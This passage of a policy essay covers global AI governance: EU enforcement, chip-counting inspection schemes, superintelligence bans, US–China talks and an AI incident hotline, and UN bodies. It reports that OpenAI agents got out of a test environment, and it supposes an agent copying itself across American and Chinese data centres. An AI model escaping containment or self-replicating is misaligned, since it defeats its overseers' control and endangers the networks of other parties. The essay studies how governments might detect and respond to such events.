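Under Article 55, the Commission seems to have the better case if a company already sells a closely related model in Europe, and a weaker one if the research model is entirely separate. If the exemption covered all internal research, EU officials could miss recursive self-improvement when they most needed to see it, because companies would be using AI to build its successors long before they sold the results. Legislators could prevent that by stating that the duty to assess risks begins when a company starts using a model for its own AI research.

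Politics may also limit enforcement. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Chloé Touzet of the French group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. Touzet wants officials to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident.

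Even confident enforcement would be slow. If proceedings open in December, they will come five months after the break-in. Punishing careless testing under the law can make the next incident less likely, but officials need other tools to stop one that has already begun. The Act also gives the EU little influence over Chinese or American laboratories that do no business in Europe.

### What would an international agency inspect?

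Proposals for an international AI agency usually take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. Countries declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and inspectors weigh it, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. They aim to notice within a month if a country has diverted 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, roughly enough for a bomb. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

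An AI agency would need an equivalent for each part of this system. It would have to measure something, inspect the places where it is found, and decide when a country had exceeded what is allowed.

Haydn Belfield's 2024 proposal, one of the more detailed, relies on counting AI hardware. Each government would regulate its own frontier companies, for example by requiring risk assessments, reports on data centre use and approval before the largest training runs. An International AI Agency would then check whether each country's rules met a common standard. A separate agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would allow only countries that passed to import the most advanced AI chips. Governments that wanted the chips would have a reason to accept inspection, and the agency would not need to regulate every company itself.

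The agency would also need to know what the chips were doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit described a way to find out:

- Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training.
- The company would keep enough records of each training run to show how it had produced the model.
- Inspectors would pick some chips at random and check their snapshots against the records, partly by repeating short stretches of the training.

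Inspectors could rely on a small sample of chips. Suppose a company secretly used 1% of its chips for a forbidden project. If inspectors checked *n* chips at random, the chance that at least one belonged to the project would be 1 − 0.99^*n*. Checking 300 chips would give about a 95% chance of catching the company, whether its data centre held ten thousand chips or a million. But inspectors can sample only chips they know about, so Shavit's scheme also requires a register that tracks chips from the factory onward.

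### Why is software harder to inspect than uranium?

Inspectors can weigh uranium to see whether any is missing, but nothing goes missing when someone copies an AI model. The copy can reach another country in hours, and running it takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Inspectors could therefore watch a training run closely and still not know who had the model a month later.

Ordinary uses of AI chips also look much like dangerous ones. A laboratory can tell reactor fuel from most bomb material because the fuel contains far less uranium-235, but the same AI chips can train a model to read hospital scans and, hours later, train one to hack power stations.

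The agency would also have to keep lowering its limit as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a training run that needs 10^26 operations today would need only about 10^25 in two years. Each lower limit would cover more data centres and more companies with no interest in frontier AI.

An agency that judged AI systems' abilities directly would avoid some of this, but it would need tests that gave the same results everywhere. AISI and its foreign counterparts are still developing such tests. Inspectors would also see some of the world's most valuable commercial secrets, and the American and Chinese governments would each suspect the other of sending spies.

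The biggest objection to modelling an AI agency on the IAEA is that the IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers do not have to open their weapons programmes to its inspectors. An AI agency that exempted the two leading powers in the same way would miss most of the danger. Poorer countries could also see it as a way to keep advanced chips from them while the United States and China carried on as before.

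A new AI agency might also open too late. President Eisenhower proposed a nuclear agency in December 1953, and the IAEA began work in 1957. An AI agency that took four years to set up would open at the end of 2030. It would have a 93% chance of opening before AGI arrived, based on the Forecasting Research Institute's figures and assuming the same chance of arrival each year. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast implies only a 25% chance that it would open before AI was better than any human expert.

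### Would only a ban be enough?

Some people think even excellent inspections would fail because nobody knows how to control superintelligence, so a company could follow every rule, pass every inspection and still build a system that escaped human control. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that in November 2026 the American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

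The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in 2025. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require owners to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about five years to reach that limit, so breaking it with an unregistered cluster would be hard.

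A ban would be easier to verify in one respect, since inspectors would not have to judge how dangerous a model was, only find large clusters and check that nobody was using them for forbidden training. But it would be much harder to agree on, because governments would have to forbid training runs far smaller than the one behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and the proposed limit is a twentieth of that.

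The case for a ban depends on how likely uncontrolled superintelligence is, and whether safety research could solve the problem in time. Someone who expects it to kill everyone will accept the loss of most future AI benefits, while someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand probably won't. But a ban and an inspection agency would both need a register of advanced chips and a way to monitor how large data centres are used, so governments could start building these before they agree on whether a ban is justified.

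### What did the United States and China agree?

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry then confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue, SCMP (2026) reported. Trade negotiators took over most of the coordination, according to an analysis from Fudan University. They already met often, which made them a stable channel, but the analysis predicted that they would steer the talks towards trade matters such as export controls.

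The two leaders met again in Washington in September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's State Council, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), used almost the same words but kept the term AI. Further promises followed a third meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November.

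| Subject | What was announced | What was still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | A direct channel for warnings | Who would staff it, what would trigger a warning and what would happen next |
| Risks and benefits | A dialogue, in which American officials expected to compare ways of testing models | How much either side would reveal |
| Military decisions | Human involvement in any major operation | What counts as major, since no written statement mentions the agreement |
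| "Joint guardrails" | Trump said Xi had agreed to them | Their content and timetable |

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Shenzhen, he described the military agreement to CNBC, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump announced the guardrails the same day but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

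The military agreement is weaker than it sounds. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in writing. The new agreement covers far more of what armed forces do, but outsiders know about it mainly from Bessent's account.

### Why might two countries settle what ninety cannot?

Talks between two governments face fewer vetoes than a summit does. If the strongest text each government would sign is scattered at random on a scale from 0 to 10, the strongest text they would all sign averages about 3.3 for two governments and 0.1 for ninety. The United States and China control most of the world's AI computing infrastructure, so an agreement between them would cover most frontier AI. They can discuss secrets that neither would reveal at a summit, and each can retaliate if the other cheats.

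The calculation is generous because it treats the two countries like any other pair, although they are rivals. They have found it easiest to agree on measures that don't threaten either side's place in the race, such as a warning channel. A slowdown would threaten that place, and Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He thought the United States led China by at least a year and did not want to "open it up". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

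Other countries have no say in these talks, although an AI incident could reach them just as quickly. The talks also depend heavily on two leaders getting on well. A written procedure with permanent staff would be more likely to survive a quarrel or a change of president.

### Will the hotline work?

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages took nearly 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in readable form. They signed an agreement on 20 June 1963 that specified the cable route, the equipment and a backup radio link. The line opened ten weeks later, on 30 August.

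Ten weeks after the September agreement on AI, neither government had announced whether the new channel was operating, according to Hà Nội Mới's *MI6 đề xuất lập đường dây nóng về AI với Trung Quốc*. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that they had not explained who would staff it. The governments may have settled these questions privately, which would be normal for a security channel.

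Suppose an AI agent starts copying itself between American and Chinese data centres when it is three in the morning in Washington. An American duty officer would need to reach someone in Beijing who was awake, spoke a shared language and had authority to answer. The Chinese officer would want to know whether the agent was an American weapon. Within minutes, both would need to give data centre operators technical details such as how to recognise the agent on a machine. They would also need a way to prove who they were, because an AI system could imitate a voice or forge a message. Governments could arrange all of this beforehand without much difficulty, but it would be very hard to improvise during the incident.

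The officers might also hesitate to share what they knew. If the agent had got in through an unknown flaw in widely used software, a full warning would reveal the flaw to the other side's hackers. The governments could agree in advance on a minimum warning covering where the agent is, whether they launched it deliberately and how to block it.

A direct channel between governments is useless if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Monthly test messages and a yearly joint exercise would help to create one.

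Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, wants crisis hotlines between China and the wider West. In a speech on 5 December, she also called for agreement on incident reporting and testing, and described recursive self-improvement as "imminent" (Wickham, *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger*). Without its own line, the British government might have to wait for Washington to pass on a warning from Beijing.

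### China's alternative

China has also built its own forums. It holds the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai every year, and at the 2025 meeting Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with headquarters in the same city. At the July 2026 conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, according to Asia Times (2026).

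A permanent organisation could do more than the AI summits, which have no staff of their own, to train officials over several years and help ministries adapt open-weight models to local languages. Poor countries have reason to be interested, especially if the American government can cut off their access to American models. But an organisation led by China is unlikely to restrict Chinese developers, and the United States is unlikely to join it. It could help governments prepare for AGI mostly with skills and access, and much less with verification.

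### What can the UN bodies add?

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two permanent bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel has 40 experts, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. They write a yearly report on the evidence but cannot tell governments what to do. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings all member states together with companies and civil society groups to discuss that evidence. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI.

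Setting up the panel and the dialogue took much of the first year. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. It planned the first dialogue for Geneva that July and the second for New York in 2027.

The UN's great advantage is that every country has a seat, including the many that have never hosted or shaped an AI summit. A minister from a small state may trust a panel that the whole General Assembly approved more than the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned. That report now keeps to frontier risks, which leaves the UN panel free to cover more of AI's effects on work, development and rights.

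Neither the UN panel nor the UN dialogue can demand a company's records, test a model or order anyone to act. In the autumn of 2026, more than 30 states asked for UN members to explore a new institution that would provide verification, which neither body does. American opposition makes the Assembly unlikely to give either body such powers soon. The panel could still help prepare for verification by studying which forms of it work.

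### Which instrument suits which task?

Most of the seven capacities needed to prepare for AGI depend on national governments. The other instruments cover what a state cannot do alone.

| Capacity | Most useful instrument | What a summit can add |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what models can do | Testing institutes, with legal access like the EU's | Agreement to use comparable tests |
| Foresight | National planning, informed by international scientific reports | A request for evidence by a fixed date |
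| Legal powers | National and EU law | Company promises that legislators can later make compulsory |
| Emergency response | National plans and direct hotlines | Introductions between duty officers, and a joint exercise |
| Resilience of essential services | National law and spending | Offers of help to poorer countries |
| Jobs, taxes and income | National budgets, with tax agreements negotiated through bodies such as the OECD | Political backing for a deal that officials have prepared |
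| Acting with other states | US–China talks, and eventually an agency that can verify | A first meeting, and a place for other countries to make demands |

Negotiations over a minimum tax for multinational companies show how a summit can help when the detailed work is done elsewhere. OECD officials spent years on the proposal. G7 finance ministers backed a rate of at least 15% in June 2021, more than 130 countries agreed in October, and G20 leaders endorsed the result at their summit in Rome that month. The meetings gave ministers a reason to settle, but they relied on the detailed proposal officials had prepared, and parliaments then had to pass the laws.

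Summits could also help governments share information. The AI Office must keep most of what companies tell it confidential. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, it can share confidential material with regulators outside the EU only if they have signed an agreement to protect it. Suppose its investigators learn how OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment. Kenya's government could use that knowledge to protect its networks, but might have no right to see it. Before a summit, officials could negotiate a standard confidentiality agreement, and the summit would be a convenient place for dozens of regulators to sign it.
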